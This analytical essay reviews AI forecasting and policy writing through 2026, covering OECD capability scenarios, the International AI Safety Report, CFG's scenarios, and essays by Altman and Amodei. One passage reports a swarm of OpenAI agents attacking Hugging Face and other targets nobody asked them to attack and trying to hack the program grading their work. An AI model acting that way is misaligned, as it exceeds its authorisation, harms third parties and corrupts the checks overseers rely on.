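The British scenarios combine AI's capabilities with jobs, security and diplomacy. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), by staff at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers only capabilities. It describes four ways AI might progress, using information up to October 2025.

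| Scenario | Scores in 2030 on nine abilities (5 = human level) | Software task AI completes half the time | Historical parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Stalls | Four 3s and five 2s, as in 2025 | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | One 4, six 3s, two 2s | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Six 4s, three 3s | 24 days | Computer chips over five decades |
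| Progress Accelerates | Seven 5s, two 4s | Over a month | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

In the Progress Stalls scenario, people still have to prompt AI in detail and check its work. Under Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant for well-defined jobs. Under Progress Continues, it carries out long projects on a computer within limits a person sets. Under Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at most mental work and can revise its own strategic goals. Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities improve more than others. One example is "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but cannot retain what it learns.

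The scores use a scale that the OECD developed with more than 50 outside experts, covering nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling objects. When the OECD published the scale in mid-2025, it gave AI a 2 or a 3 on every ability, based on the systems of late 2024. Hobbs and colleagues used those scores as their starting point for 2025, so their baseline was already about a year old.

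The task lengths come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and like those in the British update they count how long a task takes a person. Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes for software tasks in 2025, a figure that had been doubling about every seven months, and projected it in four ways:

- **Stalls:** the length doubles once more and then stops growing.
- **Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
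- **Continues:** the length keeps doubling every seven months.
- **Accelerates:** each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before.

The OECD counted a month as 43,830 minutes, which is a calendar month of round-the-clock work. The 24 days in Progress Continues are therefore about 14 forty-hour weeks, much more than the "month" of human work in the summary. The OECD also admits that the 10% in Progress Accelerates is "relatively arbitrary". At 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% in 2034.

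Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, and the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios. Most of what the interviewees expected for 2030 matched the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenarios. Some also thought a plateau was plausible, and some thought superintelligence (AI that surpasses the most capable people at nearly everything) was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities because they thought the evidence was "insufficient to discount" any of the scenarios.

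The OECD paper leaves out what AI would do to jobs, security or democracy in each trajectory. It treats policy only as a cause, for example when a government accidentally stalls AI development, and its only advice to policymakers is to consider the full range of trajectories. A minister could not use the paper alone to stress-test a law. It is more useful as one input to a risk assessment, which is how the International AI Safety Report used it.

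### From capabilities to risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the assessment, and more than 100 experts guided this edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no policy recommendations but is meant to help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

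A range of futures lets a government prepare for a danger before anyone can show that it is coming. Bengio explains in the foreword that his team added the OECD's scenarios, together with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, to make the range of outcomes more specific. A chapter on capabilities by 2030 comes before the chapters on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The summary condenses the four scenarios into one sentence with three possibilities. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps for lack of data or energy; it could continue at its current rate; or it could "accelerate dramatically" if AI begins to speed up AI research.

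The law firm Trowers described the OECD's four scenarios along with the seven-month doubling time, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* repeats that AI could slow or plateau. Neither summary indicates which outcome the experts thought more likely.

The OECD presents its paper as a contribution of "empirical foresight" to the Safety Report, but the two publications are not independent. Of the nine experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, one was Bengio, six were senior advisers to his report, and one worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, which provided the report's secretariat. The Safety Report's writers also commented on the OECD paper. This overlap kept the two consistent and probably made both better informed. But it also means that agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right, and a mistake in the starting point could easily pass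 into both.

### The OECD's earlier list of preferred futures

The OECD had begun its work on AI futures by asking which ones its experts wanted. Its Expert Group on AI Futures dates from 2023, and its three chairs were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. According to the OECD's summary of a meeting that September, the work went as follows:

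1. Staff and members drew up 131 items, made up of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.
2. Members scored each from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could do about it.
3. Hamish Hobbs, who later drafted the trajectories paper, took items from the top fifth for importance that were also in the top half for actionability. He turned them into six desirable and six undesirable futures.

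The desirable futures included widely shared benefits, controls on concentrated power, and real democratic oversight of AI by the public. The undesirable ones included frequent misuse by malicious actors and a "race to the bottom" on safety between countries. Each future had one line in a table, with no account of how it might come about. Staff planned to build scenarios from these futures and look for policies that would "push us towards the beneficial futures". This is backcasting, and it makes the exercise normative even though half of the futures are undesirable.

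The filter for actionability also affected the result, because a danger that members considered grave but governments could do little about would have been left out of the futures. Members asked staff to make clear that a low score meant a problem was hard to act on, not that it was unimportant. In the trajectories paper, Hobbs and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach, describing the pace of AI progress, which most governments cannot control, and leaving out what governments should do.

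By June 2024 the group had settled on 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and drafted a report with the ten most important of each (OECD summary of its fifth meeting). It also compared these priorities with what governments were already doing. Its members disagreed about artificial general intelligence. Some wanted a separate workstream on what to do if it arrived by 2027, while others thought it already got too much attention. One said big companies were using the subject to raise money. Another member asked for "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and familiar faults remain. The variants in the 2026 paper, such as Forgetful AI, are similar.

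The Expert Group produced an agenda for governments, and the trajectories paper described a range of conditions in which governments might have to carry it out. Hobbs and colleagues did not check the 66 policy options against the four trajectories to see which options would come too late if progress accelerated.

### Five scenarios with consequences

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, includes the consequences in its scenarios. It arranges five scenarios by how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop the most advanced systems. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

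Plateau shows why consequences matter for risk. AI hits technical limits, and one company bets on a last, very large training run. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, cheap systems become ordinary tools, and people have time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download. A research collective breaks its safeguards, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of attacks on small companies and local governments. A future that CFG counts as gradual can therefore still be dangerous, and a reader could not learn this from the OECD's capability scores.

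To build the set, CFG listed 25 factors and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. Each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The analysts discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant ones, grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with 20 experts. The analysts did not invite people with direct ties to industry. Hobbs and Docherty contributed as individuals, so some of the same people worked on both exploratory sets.

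Choosing scenarios for their relevance biased the set towards bad outcomes. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its analysts say they did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because the happier future was unlikely. The scenarios are therefore not evidence that open models lead to disaster. Like the OECD, CFG gave no likelihoods, although one of its main findings is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

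### The range against the events of 2026

When the OECD's paper came out in February 2026, AI coding ability had already passed the lowest of its four trajectories. The Government Office for Science reported that leading models had reached coding tasks of 12 hours that month, while the lowest trajectory, Progress Stalls, puts them at 4 hours in mid-2030.

The middle of the range was also too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months, and expected that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. From 12 hours, that pace would reach the level of Progress Continues in late 2027, nearly three years early. Even the old pace, a doubling every seven months, would reach it in 2029. The OECD's Progress Continues trajectory therefore assumed a slowdown from the trend at the time.

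By November the pace at one leading company was even faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, one of the causes Hobbs and colleagues gave for the Progress Accelerates scenario. Their evidence against that scenario included a 2025 METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

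Results in mathematics were the most striking. Hobbs and colleagues cited FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems on which the best score rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In the Progress Continues trajectory, AI outclasses experts in many forms of structured reasoning by 2030, which it has arguably already done in mathematics.

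AI is still much weaker at choosing and judging research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, one model's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other's achieved 2%. Robots also lag. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports 96% success at picking and packing car parts, but this was on a production line, and Progress Slows already allows for capable robots in such controlled settings.

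The pace of 2026 therefore fits Progress Accelerates best, at least for work on a computer. The mix of abilities looks more like "Digital-Only AI", a variant of Progress Continues in which AI improves quickly at mental work but stays poor at physical tasks. Neither slow scenario describes the year, and neither does CFG's Plateau, in which progress has flattened further by late 2026 and money for large training runs has run out. By contrast, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to about $740 billion in total.

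### Whether the slow scenarios deserved equal standing

There is a good case for including the slower trajectories. In October 2025 some respected researchers expected a plateau, and a paper that ruled it out would have lost readers who agreed with them. Governments also need a slow scenario to test plans that count on savings from automation. Developments in 2026 have not settled whether progress will plateau. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off, and limits on power, chips or investment could still cause this.

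The argument that giving the scenarios equal standing misled readers rests on what Hobbs and colleagues already knew. Their interviewees' expectations clustered around the two middle scenarios. They thought some new algorithmic advances were likely before 2030, and expected at least small gains even if scaling disappointed. Their own evidence therefore made Progress Stalls less likely than Progress Continues, but both got the same space and the same label, "plausible". The possibility that the fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 appeared only in an annex. An official who read the summary and prepared for the middle of the range would have prepared for slower progress than the trend at the time.

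The second case is stronger, though the plateau's starting date and the missing likelihoods are bigger faults than its inclusion. A plateau beginning in 2028, at a much higher level of ability, would have tested the same plans and stayed credible for longer. Even rough likelihoods with wide ranges would have helped officials with limited budgets, as they would have in Britain. CFG gave no likelihoods either, but readers can check its year-by-year stories against events. They can set Plateau aside because the developments it describes by late 2026 did not happen.

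## Essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have published essays for the general public on their personal websites about what AI will do for people and roughly when. They have been more willing to make predictions than the OECD's staff, who described four rates of AI progress and declined to say which was most likely. As heads of frontier labs, they can act on much of what they write, though they cannot pass laws or allocate national budgets.

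### Altman on abundance

In *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), published on 23 September 2024, Altman predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things "that would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". VentureBeat quotes his examples: "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics". He also thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and three thousand would be December 2032.

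Altman said the future he predicted depended on computing power and energy. If AI remained scarce, he warned, wars could break out and AI might become a tool for rich people, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. He expected most jobs to change more slowly than people think, and granted that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story". His most specific warnings concern a world with too little AI. His remedy was more chips and electricity, which OpenAI also needed to grow. The warning may still be sound, since scarce computing power would go to whoever could pay most for it.

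In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do useful physical tasks in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant", and with those two people could in theory have anything else, given "good governance", a condition he put in brackets. His forecast for 2026 was right and perhaps too modest. Understanding AI reported that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

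Altman was more concrete about risk this time. He warned that a small misalignment, a gap between what an AI system does and what people want from it, could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system. He expected "whole classes of jobs" to disappear, but thought the world would get rich enough to try policies it could never afford before. He suggested that developers first solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably pursues what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. The order matters because giving everyone a system that nobody can direct would spread the problem. But if the takeoff had already started, companies could well begin distributing superintelligence before they had solved alignment.

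### Amodei on a compressed century

Amodei wrote at far greater length and showed more of his reasoning. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he assumed that "powerful AI" would arrive fairly soon, perhaps as early as 2026, and asked what could happen in the following five to ten years "if everything goes right". He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is a what-if scenario because everything in it follows from one assumed event. It is also a normative vision, because Amodei wants this future and wrote partly to make others want it.

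In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argued that five things would limit how much extra intelligence could help, namely the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells, for instance, grow at their own pace however clever the scientist is. He therefore rejected both the idea that AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

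Amodei argued that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei inferred that the field is short of talent more than of time or money. If so, AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He expected clinical trials to slow this down less than people think, because trials take longest for drugs that barely work.

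From this Amodei guessed that medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. The lifespan guess is the weakest. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but he admits that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly of children, and that slowing old age is a different problem.

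He called the risks of AI "the only thing standing between us and" this future, and for the most part left them out. He also explained why he and Anthropic had said so little about benefits before:

1. Market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people could still change the risks, so talking about risks achieved more.
2. An AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist.
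3. He disliked leaders who spoke as if they were prophets with a mission to save everyone.
4. Talk of uploaded minds and space travel made the subject seem like a fantasy for a small subculture.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed something to fight for: "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough."

Amodei's first reason conflicts with the claim that visions steer investment. He believed the market was already steering it, and he wanted a hopeful essay to get people to put aside their quarrels and deal with the dangers.

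### Four moves in two essays

Emilio Barkett, in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace* and found the same four rhetorical moves in both.

| Move | Altman | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclaiming prophecy while prophesying | Admits the story won't be entirely positive, then returns at once to the "tremendous" upside | Criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts the end of most disease |
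| Presenting AGI as inevitable | Places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up years of research as "deep learning worked" | Writes that humanity "was already headed" towards democracy and that AI offers a quicker way there |
| Conceding risks inside an optimistic frame | Compares workers who fear for their jobs to lamplighters, whose work nobody misses | Lists limits on what intelligence can do, then predicts a century of progress in a decade |
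| Implying that the firm is indispensable | Uses "we" for humanity and for AI developers without marking the change | Keeps Anthropic in the background of a future that depends on what Anthropic builds |

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with different attitudes to risk, so they had good reasons to sound different. Barkett argues that they sound alike because they are in similar positions. Both run private frontier AI companies that face few rules and heavy public scrutiny, and neither answers to voters. An essay about the future of civilisation lets such a company present its commercial project as a public one.

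Inevitability is the best supported of the four, and Barkett missed the plainest evidence for it. Amodei writes in the list of reasons at the start of his essay that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)". Amodei was more careful about politics than Barkett suggests, and began his sentence about where humanity was heading with "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

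Barkett argues that an ordinary caveat narrows the claims that come after it, whereas Amodei's remarks about prophets leave his forecasts just as large. That is true of those remarks, but Amodei's five limits do narrow the forecasts, and they are why he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Barkett thinks the limits mainly make guesses look like calculations, and Amodei does concede that he had no rigorous method for his list of cures. Still, a reader can dispute Amodei's specific premises, which is hard to do with a prophecy. A biologist could, for example, reject the premise that medicine is held back by a lack of tools.

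Barkett describes Altman's line about an imperfect story as his only concession to risk, but Altman also warns about war and inequality. He uses those warnings to argue for more computing power, so they fit the optimistic frame rather well. Ben Grosser made the same criticism by redacting the essay. In his copy of *The Intelligence Age* (Altman and Grosser, 2024), most of the words left visible are about growth, such as "dramatically more", "scale" and "much more".

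The fourth move is the hardest to assess because Barkett infers it from what the two men leave out. Amodei hardly mentions Anthropic in his essay, and Barkett counts that as a subtle kind of self-promotion. But a critic would have called the essay an advertisement if Amodei had mentioned the company on every page, so the omission is not much evidence for the theory. Amodei's later essays are a better test because he discusses the company openly in them.

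### What the comparison gets wrong and leaves open

Barkett's paper gets several details wrong, but the errors don't undermine its comparison. Barkett dates Altman's essay to October 2024 and Amodei's to the following month in the introduction, but correctly gives 23 September and October in the data section. Barkett also puts Amodei's essay at about 10,000 words, when it has over 14,000. The figure of about 1,000 words for Altman's looks right, since Grosser's copy fills five printed pages.

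The other slips matter more, because they concern what Amodei left out and what he criticised. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic, one in the opening sentence and one much later, but Amodei names the company twice in his opening paragraphs alone. Barkett also writes that neither essay mentions the commercial side of AI, but Amodei attributes the technology's development to "powerful market forces". Barkett quotes him as calling grand talk of AI "quasi-religious" in 2024, but the phrase in that essay is "essentially religious terms". Amodei used "quasi-religious" in a January 2026 essay to describe people who exaggerate AI's risks.

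Barkett studies only two texts, and chose them partly because both are essays written by chief executives for general readers within the same few weeks. Barkett proposes a further study covering Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which could show whether the moves are specific to firms in this position. The two chief executives are also not fully independent of each other. Amodei used to work at OpenAI, and Lawfare recounts that he left because he feared it did not take the dangers seriously enough. After years at the company, he could easily share its picture of the future.

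Some of these rhetorical moves also appear outside the AI companies. Bareis and Katzenbach found politicians in four countries presenting AI as inevitable and themselves as the people to guide it. The politicians claim this role openly, whereas the chief executives Barkett studied only imply their own importance. Still, the overlap suggests that part of the pattern is common in persuasive writing about technology in general.

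Barkett treats the essays as attempts to establish a shared vision, but acknowledges having no evidence about readers and leaves open whether the essays persuaded anyone.

A simpler explanation, which Barkett takes seriously, is that the essays are signals to investors and regulators. Talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and talk of curing disease makes strict rules look heartless. The timing of Altman's 2024 essay fits this explanation. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether the essay was meant to help close a funding round of more than $6 billion or to get ahead of a backlash against it, though he allowed that Altman might just have had free time.

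Barkett argues that it is incomplete to read these essays as advertising. A chief executive who writes about the future of civilisation, on this account, also creates a new public role as humanity's authorised guide to the technology, which later essays can draw on. If the essays are only advertising, disclosure rules might be enough. If they help to create authority, critics would need settings where companies have to defend their interests as interests, on equal terms with everyone else. Close reading can't settle which explanation is right, since the essays would read much the same either way. Evidence of how investors reacted would help more.

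### Did hope crowd out risk?

Amodei wrote much more about risk after writing about benefits, so the subject of benefits did not crowd out his concern with risk. *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on 26 January 2026 and runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Three more essays followed that year: *Policy on the AI Exponential*, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for stricter measures each time.

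| 2026 | Essay | What Amodei wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Voluntary action by companies, and limited rules while evidence of danger accumulates |
| June | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Mandatory tests for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research |
| September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Outside evaluators working inside every frontier lab, limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries, and attempts to coordinate with authoritarian ones |
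| November | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | A law that requires risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limits how fast AI can improve itself |

In the January essay, Amodei starts from the same imagined "country of geniuses" and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. He names five dangers: the geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, terrorists might use them, a dictator or company might use them to seize power, and the geniuses might cause mass unemployment or change the world too fast for it to stay stable.

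Governments may neglect risk even when writers with hopeful visions do not. Amodei wrote in January that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions", which is very close to the claim that hopeful visions crowd out attention to risk. He blamed the way some people had warned about AI, not hopeful visions. In his account, some of the least sensible people worried about AI became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The subject then became partisan, he wrote. If he is right, exaggerated warnings did more to crowd out attention to risk than promises of cures did. But he offers this as an impression, and he has some interest in blaming his more alarmed critics. President Trump's repeal of the Biden order, which the 2024 Republican platform had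 promised, fits his account of partisanship.

Events explain the change in Amodei's demands better than any earlier essay does. In September he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its successors. In 2025 Altman had called an early form of this process one of the most exciting things about AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

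In 2023, when quite a few people were asking for a pause, he thought it made little sense. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

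### The call for a slowdown and who backed it

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, before Amodei's request, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. They pointed out that competition puts every company under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

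Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September essay the day it came out, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns.

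This kind of support commits a company to little, because Amodei was proposing a coordinated slowdown, and a company that agrees to one has promised nothing until its rivals do the same. He also wrote that "pacing" would not mean halting training or technical progress. In September, Anthropic acted alone in giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Nolan (2026) describes as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. This is a real concession. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators inside the company make that choice harder to abuse, but they don't slow development.

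### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. In September Amodei acknowledged that people accused Anthropic of it. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had co-signed America's AI Action Plan, applied the phrase to the November proposals. Critics suspect that a rich company asks for rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, and frightens the public into agreeing.

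Anthropic's lobbying in October gave its critics a different reason to be suspicious. Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, had introduced in July:

- **Evaluators.** Both bills require outside evaluators, but in Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.
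- **Blocking a model.** The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, to users and to the public.
- **State laws.** Both bills override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

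Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on AI that escapes its containment or automates AI research. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted Trump's order on AI to go further and require testing. In October, Anthropic was proposing a law that would make it very hard for the government to block anything.

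Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He added that the ideas in the September essay were so new that staff were still working out "if or how" to turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company does not ask Congress for its ideal law, but objects that a draft sets the starting point for negotiation and that this one showed what Anthropic would settle for. In his view, which Hashim quotes, the company fears government rules for itself more than a government too weak to bind everyone.

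The two charges against Anthropic can hardly both be fully true, because a company that wanted strict rules to crush smaller rivals would not have drafted lax ones. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself might well have written this bill, and Hashim thinks the administration's unpredictable treatment of Anthropic had made the company defensive. Anthropic may also have been guessing at what Congress would pass.

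The November essay came out on the 30th, weeks before the Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. His five principles were much tougher than the October draft. They included limits on using AI to build better AI, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

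### Can a warning legitimise a company?

Barkett's four moves also appear when the subject is danger rather than hope. In January Amodei criticised people who talk about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", then wrote that the threat might be the most serious to national security in a century. He described humanity's passage through it as "inevitable". This time his concession was on the hopeful side, that the odds were good if people acted carefully. The essay gives some support to Barkett's view that the pattern comes from the author's position, but the pattern would also appear if Amodei simply writes that way.

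In November Amodei makes the fourth move explicit, arguing that by building AI carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

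So an essay about the dangers of AI also argues that Anthropic should build it, and preferably lead. Warning of danger may even serve a company better than promising benefits. Readers who believe that AI will cure cancer have a reason to want it from any competent lab, while readers who believe that a careless lab could cause a catastrophe have a reason to prefer a careful one. Legitimation also requires that the decision come before its justification, and Anthropic chose to build frontier AI about six years before the essay.

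Some readers responded with trust. Lawfare's reply to the January essay accepted that Anthropic seems to hold itself to different standards from other labs. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the idea that Amodei was protecting his market position and praised his intellectual honesty. Quartz was warier, writing that the essay read partly as "a positioning statement". These few writers chose to respond to the essay, and they may already have thought well or badly of Anthropic.

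Critics can also judge a company by its own warnings. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes how Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, suddenly had to defend itself. A firm that had never warned anyone could have circulated the same draft and attracted much less anger. After the backlash, Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws, and about six weeks later Amodei published his stricter principles. He may have planned them already, but the sequence looks like Van Lente's account of a promise turning into a requirement.

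Amodei has also, in a way, met Barkett's demand that AI companies should have to appear in public as commercial actors. In the November essay he wrote openly about revenue, competition and Anthropic's lead, and used them to argue that the company's commercial success is good for safety. Acknowledging this commercial interest did not weaken Anthropic's claim to be indispensable, probably because he was writing on his own website, where nobody could cross-examine him.

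The claim rests on the premise that careful people do more good inside a frontier lab than outside it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, rejects that premise, and in October he told people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies.

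## OpenAI's policy papers and its own scenarios

In 2025 Altman suggested that AI would make the world rich enough to try policies it could never afford before. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a list of such policies in a paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First". Altman compared it to the New Deal, the labour laws and social insurance of 1930s America. A few months earlier, OpenAI had also produced four exploratory scenarios for the contest between American and Chinese AI.

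### Twenty ideas for a world with superintelligence

OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the 13-page paper, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"* quotes the opening, where OpenAI says that "we're beginning a transition toward superintelligence". The paper defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. This standard is demanding because a mathematician with a good AI model is much harder to beat than one without.

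In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes OpenAI's description of the future it wants. Living standards would rise for everyone through lower costs and better health and education. New institutions and technical safeguards would keep advanced systems under control. People everywhere would be able to use affordable AI, although the most powerful systems might stay restricted. OpenAI adds that if only a few people control AI and benefit from it, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise".

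OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists eleven proposals for the economy and nine for safety and accountability. These are the main ones, with some details of tax and working hours from The Decoder:

| Subject | What OpenAI proposed |
| --- | --- |
| Wealth | A public wealth fund that invests in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and can pay the returns to every citizen |
| Tax | Higher capital gains tax for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, so that public programmes depend less on wages |
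| Work | Trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |
| Safety net | Cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically once disruption passes a set threshold |
| Access and power | A "Right to AI", meaning affordable access for everyone, and a faster expansion of the electricity grid |
| Safety | Audits of the few most dangerous models, reports of failures and near-misses, and plans for containing AI that escapes control |

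OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory", using "exploratory" to mean tentative. The paper is a normative vision, though it is vaguer than America's AI Action Plan about who must act. OpenAI concedes that "no one knows exactly how this transition will unfold", in a passage quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*. But it assumes that the transition is happening and that the result will be extremely productive, and none of its twenty ideas is to slow the transition down.

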